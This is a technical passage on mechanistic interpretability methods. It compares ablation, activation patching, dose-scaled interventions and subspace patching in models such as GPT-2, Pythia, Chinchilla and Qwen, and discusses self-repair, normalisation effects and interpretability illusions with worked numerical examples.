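To find the cause, the researchers remeasured every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 (in the paper's numbering), for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than in the intact run, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

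The MLP layers changed differently. Several late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that raised this logit, those MLP layers lowered it less, as in the erasure case. The choice of token does not explain the negative contributions. The leading answer is the token with the highest logit after all the layers' contributions are added, so choosing it should make a typical layer's contribution look more positive.

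The researchers then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the sum with the ablated layer's direct effect across all prompts. When they ablated attention layer 23, compensation for the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. At middle depths, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 3 would have a total effect of about 0.9. Most of the response to ablating early layers came from attention, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from late MLP layers.

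These percentages are for ablating an attention layer. The researchers also ablated MLP layers, but the amount of self-repair may be different there.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout during training produced them. Chinchilla 7B also shows self-repair, but DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favour models that tolerate the loss, but they did not test this.

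### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer while a model recalls facts is a drastic change on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda instead resample-ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, a large collection of documents. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B and repeated the test in other models of several sizes and families. Each head matters on only a small share of tokens, so they focused on the 2% where its direct effect was largest.

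Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, in which later components offset the loss of a head's direct effect, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, later components could offset almost none of the direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

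They identified two contributing mechanisms, the first of which is normalisation. Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so no layer follows a head in the last block. Ablating such heads still did less damage than their direct effects implied. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation's scaling factors before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

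Removing a head usually shortens the stream vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. If the score is a logit difference of 3.5 instead of the logit of 15, the same rescaling adds back only 0.07.

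Ablating one head in the last block of Pythia-160M gave a ratio $S/S'$ above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that block sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been promoting that answer. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

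Normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The researchers treat this figure as a rough indication. They calculated the percentage for each token and clipped it to between 0 and 100, so random variation around zero would still give a positive average. They also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the opening example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.9 and 30% of the self-repair is 0.6.

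The second mechanism is erasure by a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 and measured how each of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer responded. In over 40% of cases, the neuron with the largest response alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neuron with the largest response usually opposed the right token, and opposed it less after the ablation. Its MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the right token, so a score for the whole layer would hide the neuron's opposition.

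The responding neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest responders on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking the largest of several thousand responses exaggerates how concentrated the effect is. The researchers estimate that about 40% of the neurons changed slightly and that many of these changes cancelled out.

### Placing ablations on a dose scale

An ablation compares the intact model with only one altered state, so it cannot show whether a later neuron switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to the change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changes a component's value in steps.

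Their scale uses two prompts with opposite answers, $x$ and $x'$, on which the component has the values $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. Let

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A run on $x$ with the normal value $a(x) = m - \Delta/2$ gets the dose +1, and a run with the other prompt's value $a(x') = m + \Delta/2$ gets −1. The linear scale through these two points is $v = m - \lambda\Delta/2$, so any replacement value $v$ has the dose

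$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

In the earlier example, a layer writes 11 on class A and 9 on class B, so the midpoint $m$ is 10. On a class-A prompt, $\Delta = -2$ and the dose is $v - 10$. On a class-B prompt, $\Delta = 2$ and the dose is $10 - v$.

| Replacement | Dose on class A | Dose on class B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean of a balanced set (10) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a set with three class-A prompts for each class-B prompt (10.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
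| Donor from the same class | +1 | +1 |
| Donor from the other class | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −10 | +10 |

Zero lies on the class-B side of the midpoint, ten times as far from it as the value the layer writes for class B. Zero ablation therefore gives the model a class-B signal at ten times its usual strength, whether the prompt is class A or class B. A dose of 0, by contrast, removes the information about class.

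Under resampling, later layers respond differently to donors from the two classes, which may explain some of the variation between donors that McGrath and colleagues observed.

Mean ablation is neutral on average, but not necessarily for each pair of prompts. Suppose one pair produces 10.7 and 10.3 instead of 11 and 9. Its midpoint is 10.5, so replacing the 10.7 with the overall mean of 10 gives a dose of 2 × 0.5 / −0.4 = −2.5. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one name mover head in GPT-2 small and on 40% for another.

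### A nearly straight response

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted and, for each model, kept 478 to 598 pairs that it judged correctly. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the opposite verdict's.

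In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the paired statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

They then set the core to a series of doses and measured what later parts of the model contributed. At each dose, they replaced a later neuron's activity with its value on the paired statement, where they had set the core to the corresponding dose. The resulting fall in the score is the neuron's contribution $E_r(\lambda)$, which is positive if the neuron supports the right verdict. Between −1 and +1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

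$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the neuron contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ is its response to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the neuron contributes −2 in the intact model, 0 at the neutral dose and +2 after a full swap. An ablation at the neutral dose would show it contributing 2 more than in the intact model, although its constant and slope have not changed.

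A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes the word "wrong" roughly follows this pattern. On true statements, its contribution rose from −1.42 in the intact model to +0.47 after the full swap. The fit is approximate, since the line gives −1.06 for the intact model rather than −1.42.

The researchers examined 81 later directions, most of them single MLP neurons and the rest parts of attention or combinations of neurons. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a direction as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero. This shows that the direction responds to the core but does not test whether the response follows a straight line.

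In a held-out test, the researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. Curves through the same three points had about one sixth of the lines' squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of each point. The average response is therefore smooth but measurably curved. Because the test averaged over hundreds of statements, a neuron that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement could still have produced a smooth average.

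The slopes have some basis in the models' weights. A later direction's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights more closely matched the core's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, but it cannot predict the slope's sign.

### How much the newer account explains

Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair happens because later components already oppose the core's signal in the intact model, and an ablation removes this opposition. For late MLP neurons, this extends the earlier findings more than it contradicts them. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, had already described erasure as present before the ablation. The newer experiments also show that erasure weakens gradually as the signal does.

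The evidence on backup is weaker. A negative slope means only that a neuron's contribution rises as the core's signal falls, whatever level it starts from. For one neuron in layer 24 of Mistral, the fitted line gives a contribution of about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at the neutral dose. This neuron counts as a counterweight, but like a backup, it contributes almost nothing until the core's signal weakens. The experiments make a sudden switch less likely for such neurons, but they don't show that the neurons opposed the verdict before the signal weakened.

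Ahmad and colleagues also tested the task in which GPT-2 small must choose between two names. They varied the signal of two name mover heads and measured ten later heads. Seven of these met their criteria for the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the name the model is about to predict. The next steepest, −0.13, belonged to a backup head. Rushing and Nanda offer a different explanation for the backup heads, in which a later head performs a task that an earlier one has left undone. They support it with an experiment in which they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. This explanation is also compatible with a gradual response.

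The two papers' figures for normalisation measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and at most 0.6% at doses between −1 and +1. Normalisation multiplies a contribution by a positive factor, which cannot change its sign, so it cannot explain why these neurons went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. The 4.5% concerns the contribution of a single neuron, while Rushing and Nanda's 30% comes mainly from rescaling the entire logit, which can restore a large part of one head's effect. Also, removing a signal reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping it does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion experiments still need a control for normalisation.

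The researchers chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to neurons with such vocabulary. They chose them before varying the dose, which prevented them from picking only the neurons that responded. The evidence from the four larger models also comes from a single task, and nobody has varied the dose in Chinchilla, where one attention layer compensated for the loss of another.

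Beyond −1, the responses level off and no longer follow the line. Zero ablation in the 11-or-9 example falls far outside the tested range on both classes, and mean ablation does so on some real prompts. The scale can still describe these ablations, but the law does not predict their effects. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may respond only when an ablation occurs.

### Ranking MLP layers

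Self-repair can change how layers rank by ablation score. Suppose a middle MLP layer has a direct effect of 3 and later layers restore 70% of it, while the last MLP layer has a direct effect of 2. The ablation scores are 0.9 and 2, so the last layer ranks first. No later layer can compensate for ablating the last one, although normalisation still can. Comparisons across depths therefore tend to favour late layers.

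Some late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading answer, so ablating one raises that logit. The layer then ranks at the bottom of a list sorted by damage but may rank near the top of a list sorted by the size of the change. A ranking should therefore keep the sign of the change. A negative score does not show that the layer is faulty, since lowering the leading answer's logit may make the model's confidence better calibrated.

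Activation patching is also subject to self-repair, because later layers recompute after a patch just as they do after an ablation. Suppose a layer contributes $3\lambda$ to the score, where $\lambda$ is the dose, and later layers respond with $-2\lambda$. Mean ablation moves the dose from +1 to 0 and lowers the score by 1, although the direct change is 3. A noising patch moves the dose from +1 to −1 and lowers the score by 2, although the direct change is 6. A denoising patch reverses that move and raises the score by 2. All three methods show a third of the direct effect, so switching between them would not reveal the compensation.

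Denoising and noising patches could give different results when a layer has a backup that switches on only when needed. If the corrupted prompt contains no information about the answer, the layer and its backup behave like the earlier OR case, so a denoising patch detects the layer's contribution but a noising patch does not.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair seldom hides the most important components, because a few have far larger effects than the rest and remain visible after partial compensation. Self-repair is more likely to hide borderline components. The risk of missing a component also grows when an automated search removes components one after another, because each removal can change how much the remaining ones contribute. McGrath and colleagues warn that after such removals, a ranking by total effect no longer describes the intact model.

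A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by reporting each MLP layer's direct and total effects, along with the change in every later layer's contribution. This method works only at the final token position, so it cannot show whether later layers compensate for the loss of an MLP write at a subject token such as "Tower". These experiments therefore do not show whether self-repair explains the weak single-layer effects at the subject in GPT-2 XL.

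## Where patching and ablation disagree about the same MLP layer

Patching and ablation can give opposite results for the same MLP layer, even when later layers reduce both scores by the same factor.

### A difference and a level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares the two interventions in an idealised model where the residual stream is a sum:

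$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that one component writes, $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the component writes it on prompt $x$, and $F_0$ is everything else. A linear readout converts the stream into a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. One unit of $v_i$ changes the score by $\beta_i$. The donor prompt $x_A$ has a positive score, and the prompt that receives the patch, $x_B$, has a negative one. The two interventions change the score on $x_B$ by

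$$\text{patching:}\quad \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{zero ablation:}\quad -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching measures how much the component's output differs between the prompts, and zero ablation measures the output's value on one of them. Either can be large when the other is zero. With $\beta_i = 1$, for example, a component that writes −3 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of 3.

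Khemais also constructs a case in which patching any one layer flips the answer but ablating any one layer does not. The construction works with two or more layers. In the two-layer version, each layer writes −0.5 on the receiving prompt and 1 on the donor prompt, and the score is the sum of the two layers' outputs.

| Run | First layer | Second layer | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | Positive |
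| Receiving prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Negative |
| Receiving prompt, first layer patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Positive |
| Receiving prompt, first layer zeroed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Negative |

The second layer gives the same results by symmetry. From patching, one would conclude that either layer is sufficient to change the answer, and from ablation, that neither is necessary to keep it. Unlike in the AND and OR examples, the layers' outputs add up, and no later layer compensates. Part of the conflict comes from counting only flipped answers, since both interventions raise the score, patching by 1.5 and ablation by 0.5.

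The proof takes only a few lines because the readout is linear. The formulas also show how to make the two methods comparable. If the researcher replaces the output with its average over the two prompts instead of zero, the score changes by

$$\beta_i\left(\frac{\alpha_i(x_A) + \alpha_i(x_B)}{2} - \alpha_i(x_B)\right) = \frac{\beta_i}{2}\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big)$$

In this model, mean ablation over the pair has exactly half the effect of patching, so the two methods always rank the components in the same order, and only zero ablation can change that order.

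Khemais connects the example to patches that overshoot, which move the score beyond its value on the donor prompt. The example doesn't show overshooting, since each patch covers only 1.5 of the 3 points between the two prompts. In an additive model, a patch can overshoot only if the rest of the model's contribution to the score differs between the prompts in the opposite direction.

The theorem assumes that changing one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged. For an MLP layer, this is guaranteed only in the last block, and only if no normalisation follows.

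### Testing the theorem on trained networks

Khemais first tested the prediction on small transformers trained to look up values. Each prompt lists keys with their values and ends with one of two markers and either a key or its fixed substitute. One marker is used with the key itself, and the other with the substitute, which the network must convert back to the key before looking up the value.

In one of these networks, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped 85% of the answers. Ablating the same layer left 57% of the answers correct for the receiving format, so it broke about half as many. Almost all the wrong answers were the ones that result from reading the substitute literally. The ablation therefore affected the mechanism that converts the keys but often failed to disable it. The patch was also a larger intervention, because it replaced the layer's whole output, whereas ablations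 in this paper remove only a few directions, estimated from pairs of prompts.

In another network, deleting part of one attention head's output made the network convert keys that needed no conversion, on 93% of test prompts. When Khemais also ablated the MLP layer in the same block, this error disappeared, and the network instead failed to convert substitutes on 97.7% of prompts. An MLP layer's apparent role under ablation can depend on what else the researcher has removed.

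Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 28 blocks, on indirect object identification (IOI) with five pairs of names. For each pair, Khemais searched 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers and found six components that together restored the answer when patched. Khemais then zeroed all six together and recorded the absolute difference between the patching effect and the ablation effect.

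| Names | Recovery under patching | Gap between patching and ablation | MLP layer among the six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | Yes |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | Yes |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | Yes |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | No |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | No |

The smallest gap (0.224) and the largest (0.852) both come from circuits without an MLP layer. The other three circuits contain both MLP layers and attention heads, so none of the gaps can be attributed to an MLP layer alone. Khemais also zeroed the components on the donor prompt, whereas the theorem describes ablation on the receiving prompt.

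A gap between the two methods' results may not indicate a disagreement. Suppose six components carry all the information about which name is right. Patching them moves the score the whole way from one prompt's value to the other's, while removing the information without favouring either name moves it halfway. If the ablation effect and the patching recovery are measured on the same scale, the gap is 0.5, although both methods have found the same components. Three of the five gaps are within 0.2 of that value.

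Five name pairs in one model and one task could not support a general claim even with a better measure. If the pairs were a random sample and all five showed a real disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as low as 55% at the 5% significance level. Khemais calls the results mixed and makes no claim beyond this model and task.

The same experiment also provides a rough check on additivity. In each of the three circuits with an MLP layer, Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP layer, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size, so the theorem's arithmetic is only approximate for such components.

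### Swapping a write and deleting it

Guo and colleagues compared the two interventions one component at a time. They took the write of an attention or MLP layer at the final token of a prompt, replaced it once with the same layer's write on a donor prompt and once with zero, and measured how far the logit difference $Y$ moved:

$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}$$

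The denominator uses the variance of the intact model's logit difference across prompts. If $\delta$ is positive, replacing the component's output with its output from another prompt does more damage than removing it, and the researchers call the component a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, they call it a substrate, meaning that the computation needs some output from the component but depends less on which one.

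The donor was one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in logit difference and in each block's direct contribution to the logits. The study used 500 pairs per task and covered factual recall, IOI and induction (continuing a repeated sequence). GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers to compare, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56. The researchers repeated the factual recall experiment with three random seeds for GPT-2 and two for Qwen.

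In GPT-2 small, MLP0 had the largest swap score on factual recall, 0.181, followed by attention layer 9 with 0.044. Zeroing MLP0 gave a score of about 0.078, so the difference, $\delta$, was 0.103. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", inserting MLP0's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. But MLP0 ranked 11th of the 24 layers by direct logit attribution, 9th by zero ablation, and 13th by a gradient method based on attribution patching. Guo and colleagues conclude that standard methods underestimate a layer that transports content.

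The ranking held only partly in Qwen, where attention layer 0 had the largest swap effect, with a strongly negative $\delta$. MLP0 was in the top three, and its swap score was 5.37 times its zero score, the highest ratio of any layer in either model.

### How MLP0 can rank both first and ninth

An appendix to the same paper reports that MLP0 also ranks first under zero ablation. For the squared score above, this follows from the published figures. In GPT-2 small, MLP0's swap score was at least three times the second-highest in every run, so no other layer's swap score was above about 0.06. No layer had a $\delta$ below −0.007, so no layer's zero score exceeds its swap score by more than 0.007. Every other layer's zero score is therefore at most about 0.067, below MLP0's 0.078.

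The ninth place must come from a different way of scoring. Another appendix ranks layers by the average drop in the logit difference when each is zeroed, and that list begins with attention layer 0 and MLP8. Increases and decreases cancel in an average drop, but not in an average squared change. If zeroing a layer raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, its average drop is 0 and its average squared change is 4. A layer whose zeroing always lowers the logit difference by 0.5 ranks above it by average drop (0.5) but below it by average squared change (0.25).

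Guo and colleagues do not state which score produced the ninth-place ranking, but they probably used the average drop. If so, their comparison changes both the replacement and the scoring rule. With the squared score, MLP0 ranks first in GPT-2 small under both swapping and zeroing, and only the size of its lead differs.

A poor linear approximation is a more likely reason than cancellation for the gradient method ranking MLP0 low. Nanda had already found gradient estimates unreliable for MLP0 in early tests, and the method prevents cancellation across prompts by taking the absolute value on each one before averaging. Direct logit attribution misses everything MLP0 does through later layers, which the researchers' own experiment indicates is most of its effect.

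In that experiment, holding the late attention and MLP layers at their clean outputs at the final token removed 82% of the squared change caused by swapping MLP0's output (95% confidence interval 77–86%). The late MLP layers alone accounted for 57 percentage points, late attention alone for 17, and the two shared the other 8. MLP0's altered output was still in the residual stream, so most of the damage must have come from how later layers responded to it.

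The clamping result is good evidence of the route by which MLP0 affects the answer, but weaker evidence of what MLP0 passes on. The late layers' clean outputs already favour the right answer, so restoring them would probably correct the answer after many kinds of early damage. Applying the same clamp after zeroing MLP0 would show whether the route is specific to a swap.

Guo and colleagues also tested the rankings by keeping only the top layers and zeroing all the others at the final token. Keeping MLP0 and attention layer 9, the top two by swap score, preserved 78.5% of the logit difference and gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the intact model. Keeping the top two by average drop preserved 26.4% and gave 57.4% accuracy, no better than random pairs of layers. This is strong evidence for the swap ranking over the average-drop ranking, but weaker evidence for swapping over zeroing,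 because a squared zero score would also have kept MLP0. The advantage shrank when they kept more layers. With eight, accuracy was 81.6% for the swap ranking and 81.4% for the average-drop ranking.

### When a constant output hides a layer's information

A linear readout shows what the sign of $\delta$ depends on. Let a layer's contribution to the logit difference have mean $\bar s$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts. With random donors, the mean squared change is $2\sigma^2$ for a swap and $\sigma^2 + \bar s^{\,2}$ for zeroing, so

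$$\delta = \frac{2\sigma^2 - (\sigma^2 + \bar s^{\,2})}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\sigma^2 - \bar s^{\,2}}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Swapping an activation does more damage than zeroing it exactly when the activation's variance exceeds its squared mean. Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for matched donors, with extra terms for the approximation error.

The layer that writes 11 or 9 scores 2 when swapped and 101 when zeroed, before division by the shared denominator. Its $\delta$ is therefore strongly negative and it counts as a substrate, even though the model gets all its information about the class from this layer. A second layer with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 would score 0.5 when swapped and 0.25 when zeroed, so it would count as a content channel, although it contributes only a quarter as much variance. A large constant output can thus keep $\delta$ from reflecting the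 information a layer carries. The swap score alone would rank these two layers correctly.

This may be what happened to attention layer 0 in Qwen, which had the largest swap effect of all 56 layers but counts as a substrate. The label means that the layer's constant output matters even more than the part that varies, but the layer can still carry a lot of information.

The linear account does not fully fit the data, however. It limits the ratio of the swap score to the zero score to

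$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \bar s^{\,2}} \le 2$$

MLP0's ratio was 2.31 in GPT-2 small and 5.37 in Qwen. Sampling error could explain the GPT-2 small ratio, because the confidence interval for the swap score runs from 0.13 to 0.24. The Qwen ratio is much harder to reconcile with the limit.

The mean-ablation results also contradict the linear account, under which the score should be $\sigma^2$ and can never exceed the zero-ablation score. In GPT-2 small, replacing MLP0's output with its mean gave a score of 0.103, compared with 0.078 for zero. For attention layer 9, the scores were 0.027 for the mean and 0.009 for zero. Guo and colleagues describe mean ablation as the gentler operation, but in their results it did more damage at both layers. Later layers evidently respond nonlinearly, and an output that conflicts with the rest of the stream seems to do more harm than a missing one. Li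 and Janson would call this spoofing. If so, part of MLP0's high swap score reflects misleading input to later layers rather than lost information.

### Relation or final word

Guo and colleagues investigated what MLP0's output contains by choosing donors that shared either the subject or the relation with the original prompt. They used 47 subjects that each appear with at least three relations, which gave 141 pairs for each kind of donor.

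| Donor | Swap score, MLP0 | Swap score, attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | Little change |

Keeping the relation fixed removes most of the effect at MLP0, and keeping the subject fixed removes most of it at attention layer 9. The researchers conclude that MLP0 carries the relation and that attention layer 9 retrieves information about the subject. The second conclusion agrees with earlier work on factual recall. The same method identified a head in that layer that earlier studies had linked to retrieving facts.

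A simpler explanation than the first conclusion is that the swap may mainly give later layers the wrong final word. MLP0's input at the final token consists of that token's embedding, its position and whatever a single attention layer has copied there. In the Yahoo example, the original prompt ends in "by" and the donor ends in "in". Prompts about the same relation often end in the same word, which would explain why a donor with the same relation does less damage.

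The final word would also explain the results on the other two tasks. IOI prompts usually end in the same word, such as "to", so a swap at MLP0 should change little, while zeroing removes something useful. On IOI, $\delta$ was −0.122. In induction, the final token differs between prompts and determines the answer, so a swap should be very harmful. The swap score did exceed 1, and in one example the right token fell to rank 3,408 while tokens from the donor prompt entered the top five. Guo and colleagues exclude this case because their theory limits the ideal score to between 0 and 1, and they treat a higher value as a sign of unrealistic activations. But a wrong final word could also push the score above 1 with ordinary activations.

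Patching MLP0 outputs from IOI prompts into factual prompts gave a swap score of 0.196, about the same as patching in outputs from matched factual prompts. Gaussian noise gave only 0.101. The damage therefore seems to require a real output from another prompt, but that prompt doesn't have to be factual.

The effect varied widely across relations. The score was 0.93 for ownership (the relation in the Yahoo example), 0.57 for occupation, 0.35 for genre, and at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations tested. The overall figure of 0.181 therefore describes few relations well. If the final word is responsible, relations whose last word is rare among the donors should score highest.

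Testing donors that share the final word but not the relation, and vice versa, would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that MLP0's output at the final token carries information that differs between relations. Much of that information may be the identity of the last word.

### Why MLP0 matters for most tasks in GPT-2

MLP0 also played a part in the earlier experiments on recalling facts, comparing years and naming the next day of the week. This fits Nanda's suggestion that it extends the token embedding. Its output at each position depends mostly on the word there. Later layers read the sum of this output and the original embedding, and training can adapt them to that sum.

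GPT-2 probably needs an extended embedding because it uses the same matrix $W$ to embed tokens and to compute logits. Ignoring normalisation, the embedding of "Eiffel" directly adds $e_{\text{Eiffel}} \cdot e_{\text{Tower}}$ to the logit of "Tower", where $e_t$ is the row of $W$ for token $t$. The embedding of "Tower" adds the same amount to the logit of "Eiffel". But "Tower" often follows "Eiffel", while the reverse is rare. An MLP layer directly after the embedding can remove this symmetry by making each token's input vector different from the vector used to predict it.

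If MLP0 extends the embedding, altering its output at a token will strongly affect any task that depends on the word there. A high score for MLP0 is then weak evidence that it performs a step specific to the task. A useful control is to replace the word itself and check whether patching MLP0 alone produces a similar change. Comparing MLP0's score across unrelated tasks would also help, since a general role should raise the score in all of them.

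### Patching one direction inside an MLP layer

The experiments so far replaced a layer's whole output, but researchers also patch a single direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations to try to isolate one piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change the model's answer even when the unpatched model does not use that direction.

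Consider an MLP layer with two neurons, $u$ and $v$. On class-A prompts $u$ is 1, on class-B prompts it is −1, and $v$ is always 0. The rest of the model reads only $v$, so the output is always 0 and nothing depends on the class. Now patch the direction $(1, 1)$ from a class-B prompt into a class-A prompt. The patch replaces the component along $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and keeps the rest:

$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0, -1)$$

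Both $v$ and the output fall to −1. The reverse patch, from class A into class B, raises the output to 1. After either patch, the output follows the donor's class, as if the layer used $(1,1)$ to represent the class.

| Intervention on a class-A prompt | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero $v$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch both from class B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
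| Patch along $(1,1)$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove the component along $(1,1)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The patch takes the difference between the classes from $u$, which nothing reads, and transfers it to $v$, which normally never varies. Ablating the neurons exposes the problem because it changes nothing, but ablating the direction does not because, like the patch, it moves $v$ away from 0 (last row). A researcher who tests the same direction for sufficiency and necessity would therefore get two positive results.

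This can happen in MLP layers. The output weights of a GPT-2 small layer map 3,072 neuron activities to an output with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Activity along some of these directions may still differ between prompts, as $u$ does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a misleading direction of this kind in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI. They checked it by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. In the example, this leaves $(0,1)$, and patching along it does nothing because $v$ is 0 on both prompts.

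Patching the whole layer avoids this error, because $u$ and $v$ then take values that the layer produces together on a real prompt. It also provides a useful check on a direction. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, the direction may be misleading. The check is not conclusive, because effects inside the layer could also cancel.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the illusions observed in practice come from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated the directions.

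The first objection can apply if we change the example so that $v$ equals $u$. The layer then produces $(1,1)$ on class A and $(-1,-1)$ on class B. The direction $(1,1)$ still contains a part that nothing reads, but patching it reproduces exactly the change that the model makes between real prompts, so rejecting every direction with an unread part would wrongly exclude this one. The original warning still holds when the read part does not vary on real prompts, and a researcher can measure that variation before patching.
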